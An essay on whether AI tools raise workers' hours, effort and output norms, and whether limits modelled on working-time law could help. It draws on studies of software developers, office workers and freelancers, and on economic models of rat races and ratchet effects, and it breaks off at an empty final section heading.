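# Limiting AI-Driven Work Intensification: What Working-Time Law Can Teach

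## Hours, pace and output norms

Work intensification is a rise in the effort and attention that people put into each hour of work. It can happen even when the working day stays the same length. Working-time law limits hours, requires rest or makes long hours cost employers more, so it deals with only part of the pressure on workers. AI makes the intensity of work harder to ignore. When software speeds up some of a job, employers, clients and colleagues may come to expect more of the whole job, and a worker who keeps to the old pace may lose ground to those who don't. Could a common limit, modeled on working-time law, hold these expectations down?

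One software company shows how the expectation can arise. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the several hundred people in research and development with a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The officer announced the goal before any of the gains had been made, and it applied to the organisation as a whole rather than as a quota for each person. The company reached it in ten months. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in the months before the email.

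Longer hours explain little of the gain. Developers were active on about one more day a month, 15.2 instead of 14.1, and the share of their activity outside office hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues estimate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Developers also did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

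All this code also had to be checked. The company's pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Software took over much of the checking, and the share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. AI had sped up the writing of code, and checking was now expected to speed up too.

An hours law would have had little effect on any of this, and three definitions help explain why. Working hours are the time a worker is at the employer's disposal (statutes differ on whether that includes being on call). Work intensity is the effort and attention a worker puts into each hour. An output norm is the amount of work that others expect a person to deliver in a given time, whether it is written down, as in the email, or only understood.

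Unwritten norms can form without anyone deciding on them. In an interview that Laura Counts wrote up for Berkeley's Haas business school, a researcher described how expectations reset after people voluntarily take on more, until "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". A manager can also set a norm with a single remark. At a staff meeting in July 2026, an employee asked Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, whether AI gains could bring back a few days off that the company had cancelled. According to Stan (2026), in *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off*, Bosworth called the question "very dumb" and said he hoped people would use the extra time to build more for users. He gave no figure, but staff could hardly have missed that he expected them to spend saved time on more work. He later apologized for being too harsh.

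A collective limit binds everyone in a group at once, whether a firm, a trade or a country, so that nobody has to hold back alone.

### What an hours law acts on

The relation between these quantities is a matter of arithmetic:

output = workers × hours × output per hour

output per hour = speed of the tools × effort

Here the speed of the tools means how much a person gets done for a given effort with the equipment at hand, and effort means work intensity. The identity is true by definition, so it cannot explain why output rose, but it lists the possible sources of a rise.

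Suppose a team works a forty-hour week, half of it writing and half checking, and AI doubles the speed of the writing but not the checking. The old weekly output now takes thirty hours, ten of writing and twenty of checking, so in forty hours the team can produce a third more at the same effort. If the manager then doubles the output norm, meeting it would take a sixty-hour week, 50% more staff, or 50% more effort per hour. If the law capped the week at 48 hours, the same staff working up to the cap would still have to put in 25% more effort per hour. Even if AI wrote everything instantly, the team would only just meet the doubled norm in forty hours, and would spend all of them checking.

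Working-time law directly limits only hours. It may also lead employers who cannot lengthen the week to hire more people. It does not limit the speed of the tools or workers' effort, and mill owners in Victorian Britain worked out early that they could run the machines faster in a shorter day.

The software company's figures fit the same pattern. Output per developer rose by a factor of about 2.1 and active days by a factor of less than 1.1, so output per active day must have risen by a factor of roughly 1.9. A cap that prevented all the extra active days would still have allowed most of the increase in output.

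How much of that 1.9 was tools and how much was effort is harder to say, because He and colleagues had no measure of how hard anyone was concentrating. Their evidence leans towards the tools: the gain began when each developer took up AI, the heaviest users roughly tripled their output, and light users gained nothing. For reviewers the picture is murkier. Many seem to have coped by looking less closely, since the share of pull requests that drew a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The identity has no term for that, because it counts output and ignores how good the output is. (The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so the thinner checking had not shown up as visible damage by the end of the study.)

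### The laws and their four forms

Britain's Factories Act of 1833 limited the hours of children and teenagers in textile mills, and an act of 1847 limited women and young people there to ten hours a day. In 1919 the International Labour Organization adopted its first convention, which set an eight-hour day and 48-hour week for industry. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 required higher pay for overtime. A 1993 European Union directive limited the average week to 48 hours, including overtime, and required eleven hours' rest in every 24. In 2018 South Korea passed a law cutting its maximum week from 68 hours to 52, starting with large employers. Japan passed its first overtime limits backed by penalties the same year. They took effect for large firms in April 2019 and allow no more than 720 hours of overtime a year, even in busy periods, and fewer than 100 in any month.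 None of these laws specified how much a person must produce in an hour.

The bluntest limit on hours is a hard cap, which no one may exceed whatever the pay. Under the *Factories Act 1833*, nobody under eighteen could work more than twelve hours a day or 69 a week in the mills it covered. Younger children were limited to nine hours a day and 48 a week, phased in over thirty months, and a child who had worked part of the nine hours in one mill could work only the remainder in another. The Act allowed some exceptions. A mill on a stream that lost time to drought or flood could make it up at three hours a week, and after a serious breakdown the owner could add an hour a day for twelve working days. Modern caps are flexible mostly because they apply to average hours. The European 48-hour week is normally averaged over up to four months, so a sixty-hour week is lawful if shorter weeks balance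 it.

An overtime premium is higher hourly pay that the law requires beyond a set number of hours. The American threshold started at 44 hours a week, dropped to 42 after a year and then to 40, with hours above it paid at one and a half times the regular rate (Newman, *Fair Labor Standards Act (1938)*). If a worker on $20 an hour works fifty hours, the last ten cost the employer $300. A second person at the same rate would do them for $200, before recruitment and training costs. The premium therefore gives the employer a reason to spread the work, but it doesn't forbid long hours. Its weakness is coverage. Newman counts about 50 million of 150 million American workers outside the act, including many in executive, administrative and professional jobs, which are the sort of office work that AI tools now reach.

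Compulsory rest rules limit work by protecting time off. The 1833 act required an hour and a half for meals in a twelve-hour day, banned work between half past eight in the evening and half past five in the morning, and gave workers Christmas Day, Good Friday and eight half-days a year off. The European eleven-hour rule still allows a thirteen-hour day, but it secures an unbroken period in which the employer has no claim on the worker.

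The last form is a cap that individuals may waive. The 1993 directive let member states allow workers to agree to exceed the 48-hour average, and Britain included that option in its 1998 regulations. The employer needs the worker's consent and may not punish a refusal. In principle, this respects people who want the hours and the money. Whether it protects the others depends on how free they feel to refuse, and they may not feel very free in a rat race, where people are ranked by effort.

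### What agents change

All these laws assume that a person's output stops when the person does, which was a fair assumption for most of their history but is now getting weaker. AI agents, which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, keep running while their user is in a meeting or asleep. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and cover its own research staff. In October 2026, its agents finished without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

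The tools' ability also varies by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In November, staff at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). It will therefore be hard to keep an output norm matched to what the tools can do.

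For working-time law, how long AI agents run matters more than how often they succeed. Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By November the figure was 5.7, or about 46 hours of agent work per researcher per day. Running time is a poor guide to useful output, and few employers have gone as far as OpenAI, but the direction is clear enough. In terms of the identity, the speed of the tools can now rise during hours when no human works.

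Shorter human hours may cost an employer less when its agents work through the night. But a cap on those hours does not reduce the finished work waiting to be checked in the morning, and there may be more of it than before. Agents may also need people while they run. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention, which could well mean a message at ten in the evening. A rule on rest would apply to that message, but a weekly cap might not if nobody logs the five minutes it took to answer.

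### What a limit has to settle

The software company illustrates the decisions involved in limiting output norms. The first is whether anything went wrong there. Developers shipped more, many of them perhaps gladly, and reviewers had twice as much to review. If that is a problem, the next decision is whether it needs a common rule. Developers might need protection if the firm compares them with faster colleagues, but not if they could keep to the old pace without hurting their pay or prospects. The answer also determines how widely the rule must apply, because a firm that holds back alone may be at the same disadvantage as a worker who does.

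A rule could limit hours, which is the familiar choice, or it could limit pace or workload. A pace limit restricts how much output or speed an employer may demand per hour, so it would apply directly to the doubling goal. A workload limit restricts how many tasks, machines, patients or cases one worker may have, and here it might cap the pull requests waiting for each reviewer. Any of these limits could take one of the four forms. For example, work beyond the norm might be banned, cost the employer more, or be allowed only for volunteers.

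The right level for an output limit is hard to choose. Holding the company to 21 pull requests a month would have given up gains that seem to have come mostly from better tools, and accepting 44 would not have helped the reviewers. A limit on the count would also encourage people to make each pull request bigger, which they did even without a limit. This is displacement, in which pressure moves from what a rule limits to what it leaves free. Whoever drafts the rule has to guess where the pressure will go.

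Enforcing a limit requires records and people to check them. The company logged every pull request with a timestamp but kept no record of effort. In 1833, Parliament provided for four inspectors for the whole United Kingdom, after finding that mills had evaded earlier rules partly because nobody was responsible for enforcing them. To get a limit adopted, its supporters must also persuade or outvote employers who have already announced the doubling and workers who have started to enjoy the tools.

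## Checking whether AI raises what is expected of workers

Before anyone drafts a limit on what employers may expect, someone should check whether expectations have gone up. People who complain that AI has made their work worse may mean that they work longer, that they work harder in the same hours, or that a boss or client now expects more from them. These changes often occur together, but any of them can happen alone, and fixing one may not fix the others.

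Suppose an insurance clerk settles 20 claims in an eight-hour day. Her employer buys a tool that drafts the letters, and she can now settle 24 without hurrying. If the employer still expects 20, she has an hour and twenty minutes to spare. If the employer expects 24, her output norm has risen by a fifth, but she is working no harder. If the employer expects 30, she could make up the other six by staying two hours longer, working 25% faster, or no longer reading the letters before they go out. She might also settle 30 without being asked, because the tool is fun to use. In that case her effort has risen but the norm has not, though it may rise once her manager notices.

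A simple ratio sorts these cases:

extra demand on people = growth in the output norm ÷ growth in what the tools allow at the old effort

With a norm of 30, the clerk's ratio is 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25. When the ratio is above 1, workers have to work longer, work harder or do worse work, unless the employer hires more people. A ratio below 1 leaves them some slack. Researchers have mostly measured one part of this at a time, which probably explains much of their disagreement.

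### Longer hours

The biggest estimate of extra hours comes from *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025), which uses American time diaries from 2004 to 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects these diaries every year, and each person accounts for a single day in 15-minute blocks. Jiang and colleagues multiplied the day's work by seven to get a weekly figure. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, which they measured by comparing descriptions of each occupation's tasks with the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, being three-quarters of the way up that ranking rather than a quarter of the way up was associated with about 3.75 more hours of work a week. Over the whole two decades, and for AI of every kind, the same difference in ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours.

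Some of their other results suggest that workers were under pressure. The extra hours were greatest where workers had little bargaining power and where firms faced stiff competition. When offices emptied in 2020, hours also grew more in jobs that could be done remotely if those jobs were more exposed to monitoring software. But wages rose with exposure too, so some people may have worked longer because their hourly pay was higher.

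The 3.75 figure is hard to accept as it stands. Patent text measures what AI could do in an occupation, and nobody asked the diarists whether they used it. Only 24% of American workers were using generative AI at work in August 2024, according to a national survey cited in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), and the diaries end in 2023. For so few users to account for nearly four hours, the effect on each of them would have to be enormous. Otherwise, something else must have affected the same occupations in 2023, and changes in remote work after the pandemic are an obvious candidate. Jiang and colleagues also left out the technology sector, so their estimate doesn't cover the software developers who feature in much of the debate. It would be safer to rely on the estimate after a rerun on the diaries for 2024 and later, which would cover the years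 when AI use became common.

Danish records that run a little later show no such increase. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large surveys of chatbot use to government records of pay and hours, then compared changes among workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with changes among those that didn't. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out effects larger than 2%. In a forty-hour week, 2% is 48 minutes, while 3.75 hours would be more than 9%. The other study compares occupations rather than adopters and non-adopters, but the gap between the results is too wide to blame on method alone.

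According to *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the Danish result also holds for intensive users, early adopters and workers who report large gains, the groups in which an effect would be easiest to find. The earlier version of the study, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), covered 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces and put the average time saved at 3%, which leaves employers little time to reclaim.

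These records omit unlogged work, such as a prompt sent from home at nine in the evening, and they don't measure effort. Humlum and Vestergaard report that employers reorganised tasks and added new ones, including overseeing AI, so the content of the hours changed while their number did not. The study is good evidence against a general lengthening of the recorded week up to late 2024, but weak evidence about anything else.

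Unpaid time is the obvious gap, and Unions NSW, the union federation for the Australian state of New South Wales, has tried to fill it. In its survey of more than 6,600 workers, *AI fails to reduce workloads as unpaid overtime becomes further entrenched* (2026), 63% had seen no change in unpaid overtime since AI arrived, and 13% were doing more. Unions NSW has an interest in the result because it campaigns for a ban on unpaid overtime. It also offered participants a prize draw and told them that their answers would guide union campaigns, which is likely to attract overworked people. Its respondents averaged 7.8 unpaid hours a week. *Too much work and too few paid hours?* (Centre for Future Work, 2025) put the figure at 3.6 hours, based on a poll of 1,001 employed people a year earlier, and found that unpaid hours were slowly declining among full-time staff.

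The union's headline also claims more than its data support. It adds the 63% who reported unchanged overtime to the 13% who reported more, and concludes that AI failed to reduce workloads for over three-quarters of workers. But someone whose overtime hasn't changed may still have an easier day. The more interesting result is that only 13% reported more overtime, even though the sample probably leans towards people with grievances about it.

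### Harder work in the same hours

Evidence about effort is thinner because payrolls don't record it. The study that popularized the idea of AI-driven intensification is an ethnography by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of Berkeley's business school. Ye spent eight months observing a 200-person technology company and interviewed more than 40 of its employees. In her interview with Counts, she described three changes. Employees took on tasks that used to belong to someone else, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, filling the natural pauses in their day. They also kept several pieces of work going at once, and some ran multiple AI agents during meetings.

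Often nobody had asked them to do more. People spoke of momentum while they were prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back over a longer period, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off. A survey given right after a session with the tool will therefore mostly record enthusiasm. One person's enthusiasm can also create work for others. Scientific American reports that the Berkeley researchers saw engineers helping co-workers who had produced half-finished software with AI.

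The study is vivid and believable evidence of how things go wrong, but it doesn't show how often they do. It covers one firm, has no comparison group and is still in progress. The firm, a 200-person technology company, might have been getting busier anyway.

de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Technostress in the Age of AI*, spread the net wider, with written answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries. When they asked for experiences in which AI had made the job harder, 59 people described extra work or heavier demands, much of it checking and repairing what the AI had produced. A question like that invites complaints, so 59 out of 121 is no measure of how common the problem is. Only ten of the answers were about changed expectations, responsibilities or relations at work. One of the people who did feel pushed wrote that "now my bosses think I can finish everything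 much faster". Thirteen said they had no such difficulty or that AI had made work easier. Work spilling into private life, which was so visible at the Berkeley firm, did not emerge as a theme at all.

In Korea, workers seem to have kept the time that AI saved them. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in mid-2025 and weighted the answers to match the national workforce. Among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, working time fell by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a forty-hour week, though roughly half of them saved almost no time. There was almost no correlation (0.008) between the time users saved and the gains in output they reported, which suggests that they did not put the saved time into more production. The share of the working day they spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage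 points. Users who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, whether or not their output had changed.

Suh and Oh suggest that output quotas are often fixed or slow to change, so these workers are like the clerk who still has to settle only 20 claims. The numbers are rough, though, because people had to estimate their present output on a scale where their output before using AI was 100, and 36% of users said theirs had gone down. Some may have been slowed by learning the tools, and some may have found the question hard to answer.

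Randomised trials are the best way to separate the effect of a tool from the habits of the people who choose it. In a trial by Dillon and colleagues between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave a Microsoft AI assistant to a random half of 7,137 office workers, who could use it as much or as little as they liked. Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Those with access spent 1.3 hours less, and regular users 3.6 hours less, while answering about as many conversations as before. Regular users also cut their out-of-hours email by about 50 minutes a week, from a little over two hours. Time in meetings and the number of documents completed changed little.

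In this trial, the tool took pressure off workers. Microsoft was testing its own product, but random assignment and automatic logs would be hard to bias much. The bigger limitation is that few of the participants' colleagues had the tool, so the trial could not show much about whether AI changes norms. The median participant had one close colleague with access, and a manager is unlikely to raise a team's target because one member gets through email faster. In effect, the trial tested AI while expected output stayed the same. Dillon and colleagues did compare people with more and fewer equipped colleagues and found no clear difference, but even on the better-equipped teams an average of only 37% of close colleagues had the assistant. Testing whether norms change would require giving the tool to some whole teams or firms and not to others.

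### A higher norm

The software company that set out to double its pull requests is the best-documented case of a norm that did rise, because its chief technology officer wrote the new norm down. It is still unclear how much of the increase AI tools made possible. The chief technology officer and his colleagues associate the announcement itself with a rise of only about a tenth in each developer's output. Output then jumped by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as that developer used it more. Their main estimate is that adopting AI and using it at the April 2026 level multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, well below the 2.09-fold rise in total output per developer.

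Dividing one by the other leaves a factor of about 1.43, an increase that AI users and non-users shared in the same months. It might come from better models, automated reviewers that sped up everybody's work, or AI tools missing from the company's logs. It might also come from people working harder because the chief technology officer had set a target. He et al. cannot tell these explanations apart, so by this ratio the extra demand on developers was between zero and about 40%. Two stricter statistical methods gave smaller estimates of the effect of AI adoption, one of them not significant, which would leave a larger increase unexplained.

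An average also hides who had to work harder to meet the target. AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Developers who maintained the company's decade-old core product were covered by the same doubling target but had much less help in meeting it. In the main analysis, 113 of the 564 developers never used the two tools.

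Reviewers coped with their doubled load by checking less. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Changes labelled as AI-made also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, even after adjusting for their size. None of this can be seen in the official count of merged pull requests.

This happened in a firm with no limit on its AI budget. Its spending on one of its main tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. A competitor that copied the firm's target without matching its AI budget would expect the same growth in output from slower tools, and its staff would have to make up the difference themselves.

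The norm can also rise for people whose tools have not changed. Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026), in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, interviewed 14 system administrators and other IT staff. One said that some projects had gone from two months to two weeks. Where privacy or security rules kept a team from using AI, its members came to look slow beside colleagues who could use it. Some of the administrators had started to judge themselves the same way. One said it felt emotionally bad to go back to a day of manual research after getting used to half an hour with AI. Fourteen interviews can't establish how common this is, but it is a hard case for anyone designing a limit. In the ratio, the growth in what the tools allow is 1, so the worker has to absorb the whole rise in the norm.

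The widest survey of how many people are affected is *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 3,362 government and other public employees in ten countries. Among those who had used generative AI, 79% said it made them more productive and 29% said it had raised what was expected of them. The paper was posted in November 2026, but the answers date from March 2025, when the tools were much weaker. More than half of South African users reported raised expectations, against fewer than a fifth in Britain, the United States and the European Union. South Africans made up a quarter of the sample and used AI the most, so they probably account for about half of the users who reported raised expectations. The sample came from an online panel and was not weighted, which makes the overall 29% close to meaningless. The figures by region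 and profession are more useful. Nearly half of users in technology and digital services said expectations had risen, against about a fifth in other professions.

Unions NSW found something similar in Australia, where one in five respondents said that employers expected higher output because of AI. Both surveys have faults, but it seems a fair guess that, when they were conducted, employers expected more of about a fifth of workers because of AI, and of a much larger share in technical jobs.

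Self-employed workers have no manager to set targets, but falling prices can raise the amount of work they have to do. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who sell design, code and writing to clients abroad. One group had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but one freelancer said people were now doing it for one, two or three. At two dollars, a designer has to make five logos to earn what two used to bring in. He said that "the easier the work became, the more the pricing came down". Clients didn't have to use AI themselves to get a discount. One woman reported that when she asked why an offer was low, the client answered that AI could do the job too.

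Hasan calls this an adoption bind, in which each freelancer adopts AI to stay ahead while rivals and clients adopt it too. Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. The freelancer with the logo story blamed inexperienced underbidders first, then template websites and AI. The interviews show how doing a task faster can lead to a lower price, but not how often it does or how much of any fall in price AI caused.

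There is a further reason to doubt that a leap in visible activity means a leap in what people can deliver. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With every generation of tools in use, developers saved 180% more batches of code changes, known as commits. They worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, the versions that reach users. New apps became more common in the main app stores, and the total use of new apps did not grow. (Software that firms write for themselves is mostly missing from these data, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only from ratings and downloads.)

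Their explanation is that people still have to review and launch what the AI writes, and that more code is a poor substitute for human effort at those stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. In the type of formula they use, with equal weight on each input for the sake of illustration, that gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

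where 1 is the level before AI. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24%. If code becomes free and unlimited, output still rises by only 26%. An employer who wanted twice the output would need 59% more human effort, however good the code-writing tool.

This suggests that the increase in finished work reaching reviewers, testers and customers is much smaller than the headline numbers, which is reassuring about intensification. But a manager who takes the 180% at face value and sets a matching norm for finished work will be asking people for more than the tools make possible.

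### What to measure first

Before the AI tool arrives, managers and workers should say separately how much a satisfactory worker gets done in an ordinary week, and someone should write down both answers. This will show whether they already disagree. Three months into a rollout is too late to ask, because people quickly come to see the new pace as normal, as the system administrators did.

The employer should next measure how much the tools speed up the whole job, not just a single step such as drafting a letter. It should take a sample of ordinary work, have people do some of it with the tool and some without, at a pace they could keep up all year, and count the time they spend prompting, checking and fixing. It should do this separately for awkward cases, like old code, and for staff who aren't allowed to use the tool. Anyone can then work out the ratio from the two measurements. If it stays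 at 1 or below for every group, there may be no case for limiting expectations, even if output has risen sharply.

If it is above 1, the next step is to find out where the excess is going. A union can do much of this without the employer's help. A one-week diary, filled in by a random sample of members and covering evenings and lunch breaks, would pick up work that payroll misses. It could also record how many tasks people had running at once and whether they took their breaks. The sample should come from the membership list, because an open invitation will mostly attract people who are already angry. To assess the quality of checking, the employer can probably use logs it already has of how long work waits for review and how much of it gets a real comment. Whether to use such logs to enforce a limit as well is a separate question.

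Employers who roll a tool out in stages should do it by whole teams, since members of a team share a norm for how much work is expected, and should keep the last teams without the tool long enough to serve as a comparison. Regulators can't run a firm's rollout, but many governments already pay for labour force and time-use surveys. At little cost, they could add two questions on whether the person uses AI at work and whether the amount expected of them has changed in the past year. Workers' answers would replace guesses about AI exposure based on patent text.

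## Testing whether the pressure calls for a common rule

A common rule makes sense when each person works harder because the others do, and all of them would prefer that nobody did. An employer's measurements may show that a group of reviewers or clerks has to put in more extra effort than the new tools save, but that alone doesn't justify a common rule. If each of them could go back to the old pace without losing anything that matters, they may only need a better manager. If they work harder because they benefit from the extra work, a limit would take that benefit away.

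In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described this case using factory hands who worked ten hours a day. He supposed that if they all worked nine, they would earn as much as before, or nearly. He thought they still wouldn't switch to nine hours unless they bound one another to it. While most kept to nine, anyone who worked ten would earn the higher hourly pay for an extra hour. Mill didn't mind a few people doing so, but he expected so many to do it that the rest would have to follow, until everyone was back at ten hours for the old wage. A law might then be the only way to keep an agreement that they all wanted, though he added that he was not recommending such a law.

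The argument depends on Mill's supposition that hourly pay rises when the whole group works less. If nine hours brought in nine-tenths of the pay for ten, a person who stayed for the tenth hour would just want more money.

Economist Thomas Schelling's 1973 paper *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* starts from a puzzle about ice hockey. Players went without helmets partly out of vanity and fear of ridicule, but many also believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Yet in secret ballots, according to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, they almost always favored a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

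Schelling also asked how many people must hold back together before they benefit from doing so. Suppose a worker who holds back loses 3 units of standing but gives everyone in the group, including that worker, a benefit worth 0.5 units. One person who holds back alone loses 2.5 units overall. If seven hold back together, each gains 3.5 and loses 3, so each is 0.5 better off, even if the rest of a large office carries on as before. A limit can therefore help the people it binds without binding everyone. It must stop them from leaving, though, because each of the seven would do better still by dropping out while the other six held back.

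### Two workers and one promotion

A small example shows when a cap helps and when it hurts. Two workers compete for a promotion that is worth 10 to each. Long hours reduce a worker's payoff by 3 because of tiredness and lost evenings. If both work the same hours, each has an even chance of promotion. If only one works long hours, that worker gets it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

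| | B works normal hours | B works long hours |
|---|---|---|
| A works normal hours | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| A works long hours | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by working long hours whatever B does, getting 7 instead of 5 if B works normal hours and 2 instead of 0 if B works long hours. The same is true for B, so both work long hours and get 2 each, although their chances of promotion are the same as if both had worked normal hours. A hard cap that kept both to normal hours would give each of them 5, a gain of 3.

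If the employer pays a bonus of 1 for the extra output, both work long hours and get 3 each, so the cap still helps, though by less. With a bonus of 4, both work long hours and get 6 each, and a cap would leave each of them worse off by 1. The dividing line is a bonus of 3, which just makes up for the burden of the extra hours.

The awkward part is that the workers behave in the same way on both sides of the line. Someone who sees two people at their desks at nine in the evening can't tell from that alone whether a cap would rescue them or rob them. Two conditions decide it:

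long hours pay the individual when (rise in the chance of winning × value of winning) + bonus > cost of long hours

a cap helps both workers when cost of long hours > bonus

In the table, long hours raise a worker's chance of winning by one half, so the first condition is 5 + bonus > 3. A cap is useful only where both conditions hold.

The promotion is what economists call a positional good. Its value depends on what others have, so extra effort by everyone cannot make more of it. Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, credits the idea to Fred Hirsch, who compared it in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) to a crowd in which everybody stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. Frank's example is the job interview. If some candidates wear expensive suits, the others have to spend more to make the same impression, and the number of jobs stays the same. The same holds for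 places on doctoral programs, which *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models as a contest decided by rank, because the number of top places is more or less fixed in the short run.

### Hours as a signal

The two workers in the table are identical, but colleagues rarely are. George Akerlof's 1976 rat race model deals with workers whose ability employers can't observe. Rosenthal and Strange's *The Urban Rat Race* (2002) gives a simple version in which more able people find long hours easier and can use them to show employers their ability.

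In a numerical example, the less able of two workers would choose a 40-hour week and the abler one a 50-hour week, and they are worth 40 and 50 to an employer who can tell them apart. Working ten hours more or less than they would choose is as bad for either of them as losing 2.5 in pay, and twenty hours is as bad as losing 10. If she works 50 hours, he can do the same and get a raise of 10 that far outweighs the burden of the extra hours. She has to work 60 hours to set herself apart, because the burden of matching her would then cancel out his whole raise. She earns 50, but works ten hours a week that neither she nor her employer needs.

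A cap has mixed effects here, whereas everyone gained in the promotion example. If the law stops everyone at 50 hours, he copies her, and a sensible employer who can't tell them apart pays both the average of 45. He ends up 2.5 better off and she ends up 2.5 worse off. A cap of 45 hours would raise their combined welfare slightly, but she would still lose. So the most able workers in such a contest may well oppose a cap, and they would be right that it hurts them.

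The best-known evidence comes from law firms. Junior lawyers at large firms, known as associates, either become partners after some years or leave. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, surveyed lawyers at two such firms. Partners share the firm's income, so each wants new partners who will work hard, and they can judge this by an associate's billable hours, the time charged to clients. The partners said that the quality of an associate's work mattered most, followed by willingness to work hard. But Bleakley (1997), in *Observations*, reports that about a third of the partners also saw hours as a very important sign of quality. Associates ranked hours first among the factors that decide promotion. According to Rosenthal and Strange, associates also said they would like to work less, even for a lower income.

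This is good evidence that hours serve as a signal in those two firms. It is weaker evidence for a legal cap, because the associates care more about hours than the partners claim to. If the partners mean what they say, they could start by telling the associates.

Census data suggest that something similar happens more widely, but on a modest scale. Rosenthal and Strange used the 1990 American census to compare full-time workers in places with many and few people in their occupation. Among young professionals in occupations where getting ahead paid well, those with more rivals worked longer hours. In the largest cities, the effect was about one extra working week a year, or less than an hour a week. Where getting ahead paid nothing, those with more rivals worked shorter hours, probably because they shared out the work. Rosenthal and Strange also found signs that hard workers move to big cities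 and that work there pays better, so rivalry explains only some of the long hours.

Long hours may also help firms identify talent. In the model in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017), nobody knows at the start who will make a good partner, including the associates themselves. The more tasks a new associate takes on, the more likely the firm is to find out. Good partners are so much more valuable than merely competent lawyers that the heavy workloads are worthwhile, and a cap on hours would leave talented people undiscovered. As evidence, Barlevy and Neal show that lawyers who leave the partnership track after about ten years cut their hours sharply, even though their hourly earnings often rise.

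That pattern fits a rat race just as well, since people also stop signaling when the contest is over. To tell a rat race from an audition, researchers would have to ask associates whether they would accept a slower or less accurate choice of partners in return for shorter hours. Associates in an audition might refuse. Unfortunately, most surveys of lawyers cover only pay.

### Norms that rise with the record

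Workers can also hurt one another without competing. In the ratchet effect, employers raise the output norm after workers show that they can produce more. The economists Lorne Carmichael and Bentley MacLeod analysed this effect for workers paid by the piece in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* (2000).

Suppose twenty clerks have just received a new tool. A clerk who shows how fast it is gets a bonus worth 2 this year, after allowing for the effort. From next year the employer expects that speed from all twenty, which leaves each of them worse off by 1 a year. A clerk who plans to stay three more years would lose 1 overall by showing the speed, so she keeps quiet as long as the others do. A clerk who plans to leave after one more year would gain 1, so he shows it. The employer will then expect more of everyone anyway, so the rest may as well show it too and collect the bonus.

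The clerks would all hold back if they could trust one another, whereas the two workers in the promotion contest would each work late even if the other promised not to. The ratchet is therefore easier to fix than the contest. Workers have often enforced informal output limits among themselves, but an employer could also promise not to raise the norm for three years after a new tool arrives. If the clerks believe the promise, a clerk who finds a faster way of working has no reason to hide it, which should also benefit the employer. The promise works best in a contract that a union can enforce.

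### What AI does to the contest

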